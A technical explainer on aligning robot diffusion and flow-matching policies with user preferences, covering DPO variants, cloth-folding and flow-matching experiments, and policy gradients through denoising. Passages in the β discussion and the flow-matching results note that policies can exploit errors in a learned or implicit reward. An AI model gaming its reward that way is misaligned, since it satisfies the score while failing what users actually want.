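# Aligning diffusion policies with human preferences and task specifications

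## What a diffusion policy is and what it means to align one

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that produces actions by removing noise. It takes in what the robot observes, usually camera images and joint positions, and starts from a block of random numbers. A neural network then refines that block over several passes into a short sequence of motor commands. The technique comes from image generation, where the same procedure turns random pixels into a picture. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) applied it to robot manipulation and reported success rates 46.9% better on average than earlier methods across 15 tasks.

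A diffusion policy learns by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, often a few hundred times, and the network learns to produce actions like theirs. Aligning the policy means changing its behaviour so that it does what a particular user prefers, or what a task requires, where that differs from what the demonstrators did. The policy before alignment is called the base policy.

### Training and sampling

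Training needs only recorded observations and the actions that went with them. The procedure takes one recorded action sequence A, picks a noise level k at random, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

A^k = ᾱ_k A + √(1 − ᾱ_k²) ε

The factor ᾱ_k is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, K, where almost nothing of the action remains. The network ε_θ receives the mixture, the observation O and the level k, and outputs a guess at the noise. The noise-prediction loss is the average squared error of that guess:

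L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(O, A^k, k) − ε‖²

Different noises could have produced the same noisy action, so the best guess of the noise is an average over all of them. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that this average equals the gradient of the log-probability of noisy actions, up to a negative scale factor. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves a noisy action toward where demonstrated actions are concentrated.

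Sampling uses this fact repeatedly. It starts from pure noise A^K and applies, for k = K down to 1,

A^(k−1) = α_k (A^k − γ_k ε_θ(O, A^k, k) + σ_k z)

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and a fixed schedule supplies α, γ and σ. Each application is one denoising step. Early steps settle the broad shape of the motion and later ones fill in detail. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler with 10 steps on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

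The policy generates the commands for the next several moments together, as an action chunk. The robot executes part of the chunk, observes again, and generates a new one. On most of the tasks that Chi and colleagues tested, executing eight commands before replanning worked best. Executing more made the robot slow to react. If the policy instead generates each command separately, consecutive commands can belong to different ways of doing the task, which makes the arm jitter between them.

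A flow-matching policy learns a velocity instead of a noise estimate. Training picks a point A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε on the straight line between noise ε and a recorded chunk A, and teaches a network v_θ to output the velocity A − ε. To generate a chunk, the sampler starts at noise and takes small steps A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ v_θ(A^τ, O), in the notation of *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026). The sampler adds no further noise, so the observation and the starting noise determine the action. The learned paths are nearly straight, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) reports that one to five network passes often suffice, against tens or hundreds for diffusion. The ten-step sampler above suggests that the gap can be smaller in practice. Most alignment methods for one kind of policy also work for the other once velocity error replaces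 noise error.

### Two clocks

Diffusion policies use two step indices, and papers use the letter t for either. Here t counts time steps in the world, and k counts denoising steps, all of which happen while the robot computes a single chunk. A_t^k is the chunk for time step t at noise level k. Denoising decreases k from K to 0, whereas the flow-matching index τ increases from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action.

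The distinction matters when judging or correcting an action chunk partway through denoising. The robot never executes A_t^k for k above 0, so checking whether a half-denoised chunk keeps the gripper out of a forbidden zone means checking a motion that will not happen. Any method that intervenes during denoising therefore needs to estimate the final chunk.

Push-T is a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One simulated rollout, a single run of the policy, lasts up to 300 time steps. With eight commands executed per chunk and ten denoising steps per chunk, a full-length rollout takes 38 chunks and 380 denoising steps. A person who watches two rollouts and prefers one gives a single judgement of the whole rollout, without identifying which of its denoising steps made it better.

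### What copying leaves out

Demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Suppose a robot is trained on demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20%. Each of these two routes is a mode. A simpler regression policy, which outputs one action and is trained to minimise squared error, will learn the weighted average of the two. If left means steering to −1 and right means +1, the average is −0.6, which causes a collision if the obstacle is wide enough. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found this failure on a physical surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. The regression policy averaged the two grasps and succeeded in 0% of trials. A diffusion policy can represent the whole distribution of actions, and one that accurately reproduces the demonstrations passes on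 the left in about 80% of rollouts.

A policy can reproduce its demonstrations faithfully and still not do what a user wants. A user with a cable lying on the left, for example, might want the robot to pass on the right every time, which happens only rarely in the data. Another user might want the robot to stop and wait, which no demonstrator did. Both situations arise in practice. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on garment folding, starts from a policy trained on demonstrations that express no preference, then adapts it to the user's favoured way of folding, out of three for each type of garment. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) considers requirements that appear only at deployment, such as the physical limits of a particular robot, and that must take priority over the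 user's tastes.

It is less clear how often the base policy has several modes to choose from. Chi and colleagues showed their policy going around the Push-T block on either side from the same position. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, sampled many actions from flow-matching policies at such symmetric positions and found a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. This should lower the score sharply if the samples split between left and right, but the Push-T score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Datres and colleagues point to the data as an explanation. They estimated the average number of modes per situation at between 1.00 and 1.07 for Push-T and at most 1.03 for LIBERO, another common benchmark. For the tissue-grasping data, the estimate was 2.27 over a 30-step horizon.

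The averaging test covers whole rollouts, so one illustrated position cannot outweigh it, and the obstacle example probably separates the alternatives more clearly than most benchmark policies do. For alignment, this means that a high success rate does not show that the user's preferred alternative survived training. In the tissue experiment, a policy of another type had collapsed to one grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. Reweighting the behaviour of such a policy would give the user no new options.

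Keeping multiple modes can also produce bad actions. A sampler that maps noise smoothly to actions must send some noise to the region between modes, which in the example is the obstacle. Datres and colleagues trained a flow-matching policy on two synthetic navigation tasks with 16 modes each. It represented all or nearly all of the modes but reached the goal in only 47% of runs on one task and 41% on the other.

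### Preferences, rewards and specifications

The easiest way for a user to indicate what is wrong is to compare two behaviours. A preference pair contains both behaviours and a label for the preferred one. For example, a user might compare a pass on the left with a pass on the right and choose the one on the right.

A reward is a number r(s,a) for taking action a in situation s, with higher meaning better. For a diffusion policy, a is usually a whole chunk and s is what the policy observes. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It gives the probability that a person prefers a to a′ as

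P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,a′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the right-hand pass is worth 1 more than the left, the model predicts that the user picks it in 73% of comparisons, rising to 95% if it is worth 3 more. The prediction depends only on the difference, so comparisons alone are not enough to tell whether both options were good or both were terrible.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's choices reflect a single score. No such score can represent someone who prefers going left to going right, going right to waiting, and waiting to going left. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a game between policies for a similar reason, though it works on image models. For robots, it also matters what the score measures. If reward is given only for reaching the goal, two unfinished attempts tie, although most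 people would prefer the one that was heading the right way. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning diffusion policies on unreliable labels, therefore uses an advantage as the score, which measures how much better an action is, counting its consequences, than the person's own standard for that situation.

A specification is a requirement written so that a program can check it. It may be a keep-out zone, a speed limit, or a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold, in what order and when. Unlike a preference, which comes in degrees and tolerates exceptions, a specification is either met or violated in each rollout, so a robot that meets it in 93% of rollouts has violated it in the other 7%.

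### The common target

Changing a policy to suit a user risks spoiling what it learned. Most methods therefore charge the new policy π for departing from a reference policy π_ref, normally the base policy. The usual charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

which is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), penalises the new policy for giving too little probability to things the reference does. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), penalises it for doing things that the reference rarely does, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) puts the contrast for language models.

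In the obstacle example, a new policy that always passes on the right has a reverse KL of log(1/0.2), about 1.61. Its forward KL is infinite because the reference sometimes passes on the left and the new policy never does. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning image models, calls forward KL mode-covering for this reason, and calls reverse KL mode-seeking. Imitation minimises the forward KL from the data to the policy, so a policy that imitates the data well keeps the rare right-hand pass.

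The standard objective uses the reverse direction. In each situation s it asks for the policy that maximises

E_π[ r(s,a) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of departure. To solve it, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that the total is 1:

π_new(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms gives r(s,a) = β log(π_new/π_ref) + β log Z(s), and putting that into the objective leaves

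β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π_new)

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_new. So the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β), which is the base policy reweighted to favor actions with higher reward.

The base policy's odds of passing on the right rather than the left are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the reward is 1 higher for passing on the right, the tilt multiplies these odds by exp(1/β).

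| β | Passes on the right | Reverse KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 0.12 | 99.9% | 1.60 |

At β = 0.5 the tilted policy scores 0.41 on the objective, taking the left-hand pass as worth 0. The untouched base policy scores 0.20. A policy that always goes right scores slightly less than that, because the penalty consumes the whole gain. Lowering β makes the user's wish count for more, but it also gives more weight to any error in the reward, and Lai and colleagues warn of instability and of policies that exploit such errors. (Some authors define β the other way up. Nahim and colleagues write exp(βQ), with Q the long-run value of the action, so for them a large β means a strong tilt.)

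Under this formula, an action with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so tilting cannot make a robot stop and wait if its base policy never does. Any action the base policy might take also keeps a positive probability as long as its reward is finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this second property for finite sets of actions, as a safeguard against collapse onto a few outputs. The same property is a defect when the requirement is "never on the left", because no finite penalty can rule out a violation that the base policy sometimes commits.

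### Why the probability of an action is hard to compute

Although the target is easy to write down, it is awkward to reach because it involves π_ref(a|s), and a diffusion policy provides samples without their probabilities. Counting rollouts gives the share that pass on the left, but most training formulas need the probability density of one particular chunk. Counting can't provide that, because a chunk of eight commands for an arm with seven action dimensions is a point in a 56-dimensional space, where no two samples will coincide.

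The density exists in principle. Each denoising step is a Gaussian whose density is simple to evaluate, so the probability of one complete chain from noise to action is a product of known factors. But many chains end at the same action, and its density is the integral over all of them:

p(A^0|O) = ∫ p(A^K) ∏ p(A^(k−1)|A^k, O) dA^1 … dA^K

This integral has no usable closed form. Flow matching avoids the integral because each starting noise follows a single path, but the calculation must then track how the velocity field stretches and compresses space along that whole path. Z(s) adds another integral, over all possible actions.

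The usual way round is the variational bound, an upper limit on the negative log-probability that is possible to estimate:

−log p(A^0|O) ≤ L_prior + L_recon + L_diffusion

L_prior measures how far the fully noised action is from pure noise, and is negligible under a sensible noise schedule. L_recon covers the last denoising step. L_diffusion sums the KL divergence between the policy's denoising step and the ideal step given the clean action, over all noise levels. Both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so each term reduces to a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. The noise-prediction loss used in training is the same sum without the weights.

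Denoising error can therefore serve as a likelihood surrogate, a computable stand-in for the probability of an action. To test whether fine-tuning has made a right-hand pass more likely, one adds noise to a recorded right-hand chunk and checks whether the new network predicts that noise better than the base network does. A fall in denoising error is evidence that the action has become more probable, but not proof, because the bound may be tighter for one network than for the other.

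### Four ways to close the gap

Methods for aligning these policies differ in what they change. One approach adjusts the network's weights using pairs of action chunks in which the user chose the right-hand pass, lowering the denoising error on the chosen chunks relative to the rejected ones. The best-known version is direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

Another approach also changes the policy's weights, but it first learns a function that scores behaviour and then trains the policy to increase that score. *PrefPI* (2026) uses this distinction to divide the literature into reward-based methods, such as DPPO, and preference-based methods, such as Diffusion-DPO.

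Steering changes how actions are sampled without changing the policy's weights. It can nudge each denoising step toward a stated aim, which is called guidance, or draw several action chunks and execute the best. Jia and How do both with a frozen policy, so the same robot can serve users whose cables are on the left or the right.

The remaining approach is to write the requirement as a formal specification and permit only outputs that satisfy it. A checker rejects or repairs any chunk that passes on the left, even if the policy assigns it a high probability.

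## The case for training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains the policy on the user's comparisons without learning a reward first.

Advocates of training directly on comparisons mostly give practical reasons. It needs no reward model, which could fit the data badly and contain errors that the policy learns to exploit. It also needs no reinforcement learning, so the robot does not have to try out actions during training. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable reward and value models are especially hard to train for tasks that depend on contact between objects. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), a baseline that learned a reward first needed a reward function, two value functions and a policy, with 9.6 million parameters in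 all, and took 16.5 hours to train. The direct method needed only a policy, with 2.1 million parameters, and took 10.2 hours on the same kind of graphics card.

Direct training can also use existing recordings of behaviour that the user dislikes. Imitation has to leave these out because the policy would copy the behaviour, but they can serve as the rejected side of a comparison.

### From the tilted policy to a loss

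Read in the other direction, the formula for the tilted policy means that any policy π is the best one for some reward, namely

r(s,a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s)

Lai and colleagues call this the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards. If the preferred chunk a⁺ and the rejected chunk a⁻ come from the same situation s, both rewards contain the same β log Z(s), and it cancels. Nobody has to compute Z. Making the user's actual choices as probable as possible then means minimising

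L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s)] − β log[π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s)] )

averaged over the preference pairs.

In the obstacle example, the base policy goes right 20% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that goes right 40% of the time has an implicit reward of log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 for the right and log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 for the left, leaving out the shared constant. The gap is 0.98, which corresponds to a user who picks the right-hand pass in 73% of comparisons. If the real user picks it at that rate, training settles at this policy. If the user picks it every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the policy toward never going left.

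### Replacing probabilities with denoising errors

A diffusion policy does not give the likelihood π(a|s) of a particular action chunk. Wallace and colleagues worked around this for image models with Diffusion-DPO. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

It begins by moving the reward from the finished chunk to the whole denoising chain A^K, …, A^0. The reward of a chunk becomes the average reward of the chains that end at it, and the KL penalty now compares distributions over chains. The algebra of the tilted policy carries over, so a chain's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the new policy and the base policy, plus a constant that cancels. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, which leaves a sum over denoising steps:

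log [ p_θ(A^0…A^K|O) / p_ref(A^0…A^K|O) ] = Σ_k log [ p_θ(A^(k−1)|A^k,O) / p_ref(A^(k−1)|A^k,O) ]

Each term is a ratio of two Gaussian densities and easy to compute. The average is still hard to compute because it runs over the denoising chains by which the current policy could have produced this exact chunk, and sampling from noise almost never produces it. Diffusion-DPO therefore replaces the reverse process with the forward one. It adds noise to the recorded chunk, as in ordinary training, and treats the noisy versions as if the policy had passed through them.

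The sum over K steps equals K times the average over a randomly chosen step, but this average is still inside −log σ. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. For example, if two steps gave margins of 0 and 2.4, the loss at their average of 1.2 would be 0.26, while the average of the two losses would be 0.39. Moving the average outside −log σ therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and a training program can estimate this bound from one random noise level per pair.

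Averaging a single step's log-ratio over the forward process then yields a difference of two KL divergences, one for each network. As in the variational bound, each reduces to a squared error in the predicted noise. Write e_θ(A) for the new network's squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A^k, k)‖² on a noised chunk A, and e_ref(A) for the base network's. The final loss is

L = −E log σ( −B [ (e_θ(A⁺) − e_ref(A⁺)) − (e_θ(A⁻) − e_ref(A⁻)) ] )

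The scale B combines β, the number of steps and the noise-schedule weights, which implementations usually hold constant. B has a minus sign in front of it because a lower error corresponds to a higher probability.

Suppose the new network's squared error is 0.10 on the preferred chunk and 0.15 on the rejected chunk, while the base network's is 0.12 and 0.11. The bracket is (0.10 − 0.12) − (0.15 − 0.11) = −0.06. With B = 20, the margin is 1.2 and the loss is −log σ(1.2), about 0.26. Before training, the two networks make the same predictions, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Two thirds of the margin in this example comes from the increased error on the rejected chunk rather than the reduced error on the preferred chunk.

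*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives one loss for both diffusion and flow matching, with these same signs. The paper points out that the gradient of this loss combines ordinary training on the preferred sample with training in reverse on the rejected one. That makes the loss easy to implement, but it doesn't stop the new network from getting worse on both chunks. If its errors were 0.16 and 0.21, both would be higher than the base network's, yet the bracket would still be −0.06 and the loss still 0.26.

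A lower loss also does not guarantee that the policy's own denoising favours the preferred chunk. The derivation's use of Jensen's inequality gives a bound, but its replacement of the reverse chain with the forward chain does not. This is Kim and colleagues' main objection to Diffusion-DPO. The mismatch between the two chains should be small when fine-tuning starts, because the base policy learned to undo this kind of noising, but it may grow as the policy moves away from the base. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) works with the reverse chain itself, though for image models.

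### Multiplying along a recorded chain

*RoDiF* avoids these approximations by saving the chain. Whenever the policy acts, the software stores all the intermediate chunks along with the commands that the robot executes. The stored chain counts as one large action, with probability

π(A^(K−1), …, A^0 | A^K, O) = ∏ p_θ(A^(k−1)|A^k, O)

Every factor is a known Gaussian. If both policies use variance σ_k² at a step, that step contributes

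( ‖A^(k−1) − μ_ref‖² − ‖A^(k−1) − μ_θ‖² ) / (2σ_k²)

to the log-ratio, where μ_ref and μ_θ are the next chunks that the base network and the new network expect on average. A recorded step that landed closer to the new network's expectation counts in the new network's favour. The paper contrasts this with FKPD, an earlier method for diffusion policies, whose variational approximation introduces bias.

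The method needs recorded denoising chains for training. These don't exist when a person steers the arm by hand or when logs kept only the executed commands, so the method can't use much of the old data that makes direct training attractive. It also takes more computation, because a full-length Push-T rollout contains 380 denoising steps and each requires a pass through both networks, whereas Diffusion-DPO samples one noise level for each chunk. The method can't be applied directly to a sampler that adds no noise, as in flow matching, because there are no Gaussian factors to multiply.

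A subtler problem is that the product is the exact probability of one denoising chain, not of the action chunk it produces. A user who likes a motion is judging only the motion, but training also makes the particular denoising steps that produced it more likely.

### Scoring segments by advantage

People usually compare segments of behaviour, not single chunks. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, summing rewards cannot separate two segments that both fall short of it. For example, if the robot starts five steps from the goal, a segment that takes it two steps closer and one that takes it two steps back both have a total reward of zero.

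Hejna and colleagues instead score segments by regret, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. V*(s) is the value of a situation under optimal behaviour, and Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The advantage is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), and regret is its negative. With a discount of 0.9 per step, being n steps from the goal is worth 0.9ⁿ. Steps toward the goal have an advantage of 0. For the first step back, V* is 0.59 and Q* is 0.48, so the advantage is −0.11. The second step back brings the segment's discounted total to −0.20. The segment that approaches the goal now correctly scores higher.

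Advantages also suit direct training, because they follow from the policy alone. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses this relation for problems with a KL penalty, where the optimal advantage is

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

β log Z(s) drops out because it equals V*(s), which the advantage subtracts. Contrastive preference learning takes the discounted sum of the remaining log-ratios over each segment and applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two sums. Its main version has no reference policy and uses log π alone. DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

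Hejna and colleagues tried this on six simulated manipulation tasks, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policies received object positions and each segment appeared in a single comparison, their method beat the baseline that learns a reward first on five of the six tasks. When the policies received camera images, the two methods performed roughly equally. A simulated judge labelled the comparisons by regret, which favours a method that assumes preferences depend on regret.

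Results with preferences from real people were mixed. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, contrastive preference learning scored 109 against the baseline's 89, but on one from a walking robot it scored 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walking data followed rules fixed in advance. None of these experiments used diffusion policies.

Choosing the wrong score may matter less than the example suggests. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a program that assumes people judge by summed rewards, when they actually judge by regret, learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. Using that approximation as a reward does little harm once one specific pitfall is addressed.

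### From whole runs to single actions

Training has to convert a label on a whole run into signals for its individual chunks, and the derivation of DPO only partly allows this. The normalizing term Z(s) cancels when both chunks start from the same state, but two runs soon reach different states.

The error can be large. Take β = 1, with a reward of 1 for passing on the right and 0 for passing on the left. Then log Z is 0.30 in a situation where the base policy goes right 20% of the time, and 0.86 in one where it goes right 80% of the time. Suppose the preferred chunk is a right-hand pass from the first situation and the rejected chunk is a left-hand pass from the second. Their rewards differ by 1, but under the correct policy their log-ratios differ by 1.57. DPO would reduce that difference as if the policy were overconfident, moving it away from the correct policy. In *RoDiF*, the situation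 also includes the starting noise, so Z cancels exactly only if both chains start from the same noise. Scoring by advantage removes Z(s) altogether, provided that people judge by advantage.

Labels on single steps can be wrong. *RoDiF* assumes that each step of a preferred trajectory is likely to be better than the step at the same time in the rejected one, and it applies the loss to every such pair. But a user might prefer a trajectory in which the robot bumps the obstacle early on, recovers, and then passes on the right as the user wished. If the rejected trajectory began without a bump, training on the first few steps makes the bump more likely. Such errors average out over many pairs, as long as bumps are equally common in preferred and rejected trajectories.

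Contrastive preference learning sums over the segment, so it requires only that the preferred run be better in total and provides little information about which steps made the difference. Wu and colleagues argue that the signal for each state weakens as the trajectory gets longer, and that long trajectories use so much memory that training has to skip some of their states.

### Nine ways of folding clothes

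*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* compares four of these losses on real robot arms that fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three ways. For each preference, the data comprised 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold, 60 of a rejected fold of the same garment, and 100 of the remaining fold, which were used to train the reference policy. Later training therefore had to teach a fold that was missing from the reference policy's data. The baseline was plain fine-tuning on the 60 preferred demonstrations alone, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss.

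Besides DPO, the study tried three variants:

- Relative preference optimization (RPO) contrasts each preferred sample with every rejected sample in the training batch, and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. At the study's settings, a rejected sample with an image similarity of 0.95 counts 20 times as much as one with 0.50. This brings the pairs closer to the shared situation that the derivation requires.
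- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs no pairs. Each sample has a label q, +1 if the user likes it and −1 if not, and training maximises σ( q (β[e_ref(A) − e_θ(A)] − Q_ref) ), where Q_ref is a baseline that centres the scores. Because each sample has its own score, a policy cannot make up for lost accuracy on a preferred sample by doing even worse on a rejected one.
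- RKO, the study's own proposal, is KTO with similarity weights, so that samples count for more when they resemble samples with the opposite label.

(Taken literally, the signs in the paper's KTO and RKO formulas would reward high error on preferred samples. This is presumably a misprint, since the policies did learn the preferred folds.)

The robots earned credit for each correct pick and place, up to a score of 1 for a complete fold. Each entry below is the average of ten runs.

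| Preference | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Trousers 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Trousers 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Sleeves 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sleeves 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sleeves 3 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
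| T-shirt 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| T-shirt 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RKO beat plain fine-tuning on all nine preferences, KTO on eight, RPO on seven and DPO on five. On average, DPO did no better than imitating only the preferred demonstrations. The paper reports consistent gains from preference methods in general, but its tables show them only for RKO.

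Scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.44 within a cell. With ten runs per cell, RKO's lead over plain fine-tuning is less than two standard errors on every preference. But RKO won all nine comparisons, which would happen only about once in 500 tries if the two methods were equally good, so its overall lead is probably real. The study's Bayesian test, which counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, put the probability that RKO is better at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

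These cells account for 450 of the study's 1,170 runs. The others varied the number of preferred demonstrations between 20 and 95, for one way of folding trousers and one way of folding sleeves. RKO outperformed plain fine-tuning except with 20 demonstrations on trousers, where it came last. RKO scored consistently lower without the similarity weights.

The source of the advantage is less clear. The preference-trained policies started from a reference policy that could already fold the same garment in another way, while the plain policies started from a model that had learned a separate folding task. According to the study, that head start made no significant difference to the plain policies, but a test in which every method starts from the same network would give a clearer answer. The ranking is consistent with the theory. The study's DPO pairs combine demonstrations with different camera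 images, so Z(s) does not cancel, and the methods that weight the pairs by similarity or use no pairs did better.

### Flow matching, with a limit on the margin

Wu and colleagues adapted direct training to vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take images and an instruction and output actions. Their models generate actions by flow matching, and the implicit reward of a chunk is

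r = (β/2) × (velocity error of the reference policy − velocity error of the new policy)

The data collection method addresses the problem of differing situations by having the failed motion and its correction start from the same state. When the robot is about to fail, a person stops it and rewinds it to a moment before the mistake. A headset shows the camera image from that moment, so the person can put the objects back in place and then steer the robot through the correct motion.

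After that, the failed and corrected paths diverge. For each later state on the failed path, the software constructs a preferred chunk that curves smoothly back to the nearest part of the correction. Both sides of the comparison therefore start from the same state, although the preferred side is partly artificial. States on the corrected path have no failed counterpart, so the software uses the same chunk on both sides. This cancels the comparison term, and the rest of the loss amounts to cautious imitation.

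The loss itself targets the odd outcome in the worked example, where a network that got worse on both chunks had the same DPO loss as one that improved on the preferred chunk. For each of the two chunks it adds the penalty

−½ [ log σ(r) + log σ(−r) ]

which is smallest at r = 0 and grows in both directions. If B plays the role of β/2, the implicit rewards in the example are 0.4 and −0.8 for the network that improved on the preferred chunk, and the penalties sum to 1.48. For the network that got worse on both, the rewards are −0.8 and −2.0, and the penalties sum to 1.90. On a single isolated pair, the penalty and the comparison term balance at rewards of about 0.76 and −0.76, so the margin stops growing. The full loss also includes ordinary imitation of the preferred chunks.

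To see what each part contributes, Wu and colleagues ran one round of training on a task in which the robot packs cosmetics. They tested starting positions like those in the original demonstrations and others in regions the demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
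| DPO and penalty | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, penalty and imitation | 94% | 91% |

Under DPO alone, the implicit reward of preferred chunks stayed above that of rejected chunks throughout training but fell to around −100. The policy satisfied the comparisons but ended up further from the correct motion than it started. The implicit reward can therefore be exploited too, although direct training was supposed to prevent this by removing the reward model. Adding DPO to imitation gave lower success than imitation alone, consistent with DPO's weak results on cloth. The comparisons helped only with the penalty in place, and most from unfamiliar positions.

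The full method was then tested over three rounds on four two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug and capping a pen, with two base policies. It succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs. These figures are less noisy than those for cloth folding because each comes from 300 runs across three separately trained policies, although all the runs used one robot platform. The most informative baseline imitated the corrections with the same mix of new and old data but didn't use the failures, and the full method beat it by 4 to 9 percentage points. The full method also beat a loss that compares whole trajectories by 3 to 7 points, which supports comparing state by state. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) includes the same procedure as one stage of a larger training system for real robots.

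In both the cloth and the flow-matching experiments, a person demonstrated the preferred behaviour. A demonstration takes far more effort than choosing between two of the robot's own runs, but it gives the policy more to learn from. When a person only chooses between runs, direct training raises the probability of behaviour that those runs already contain. *PrefPI* describes this as the aim of earlier preference methods.

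## The case for learning a score of behaviour first

A user's comparisons can also train a separate model to score behaviour. The model can rate runs that nobody has labelled, so the robot can try something and become more likely to repeat it if it scores well. The policy can therefore learn motions that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the labelled pairs. With direct training, the policy cannot learn from new runs until a person labels them.

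People who favour this route start from the limits of imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argue that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Human corrections fix large mistakes, but they interrupt the robot, vary in quality and do little for subtler things such as speed. More demonstrations may not help much either. In *ReinFlow*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that more training data did not consistently improve the policy, whereas trial and error improved it at every amount of data they tried. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, goes further and expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards.

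The labels are also easy to collect. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, estimate that a robust diffusion policy needs 100 to 200 demonstrations per task, and a new preference would normally require new demonstrations. Their method only requires a person to compare pairs of states.

The score may be a reward model fitted to comparisons, a model of how strongly behaviour shows some quality, or a value function that predicts how soon the robot will finish. Training can use any of these in two ways. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act and adjusts its weights to raise the score. Conditioning gives the policy the score as an extra input during training, so a user can request a high score at run time.

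### A policy gradient through denoising

Suppose that R(A^0) is the score of a finished action chunk. Reinforcement learning looks for network weights θ that maximise its average,

J(θ) = E[R(A^0)] = ∫ p_θ(A^0 … A^K | O) R(A^0) dA^0 … dA^K

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of this average is itself an average over sampled chains:

∇J = E[ R(A^0) ∇log p_θ(A^0 … A^K | O) ]

The logarithm turns the chain's probability into a sum with one term per denoising step. The starting noise does not depend on θ, so its term vanishes and leaves

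∇J = E[ R(A^0) Σ_k ∇log p_θ(A^(k−1) | A^k, O) ]

Every term is the gradient of a Gaussian log-density, which a program can compute. The score itself doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a simulator, a neural network or a person.

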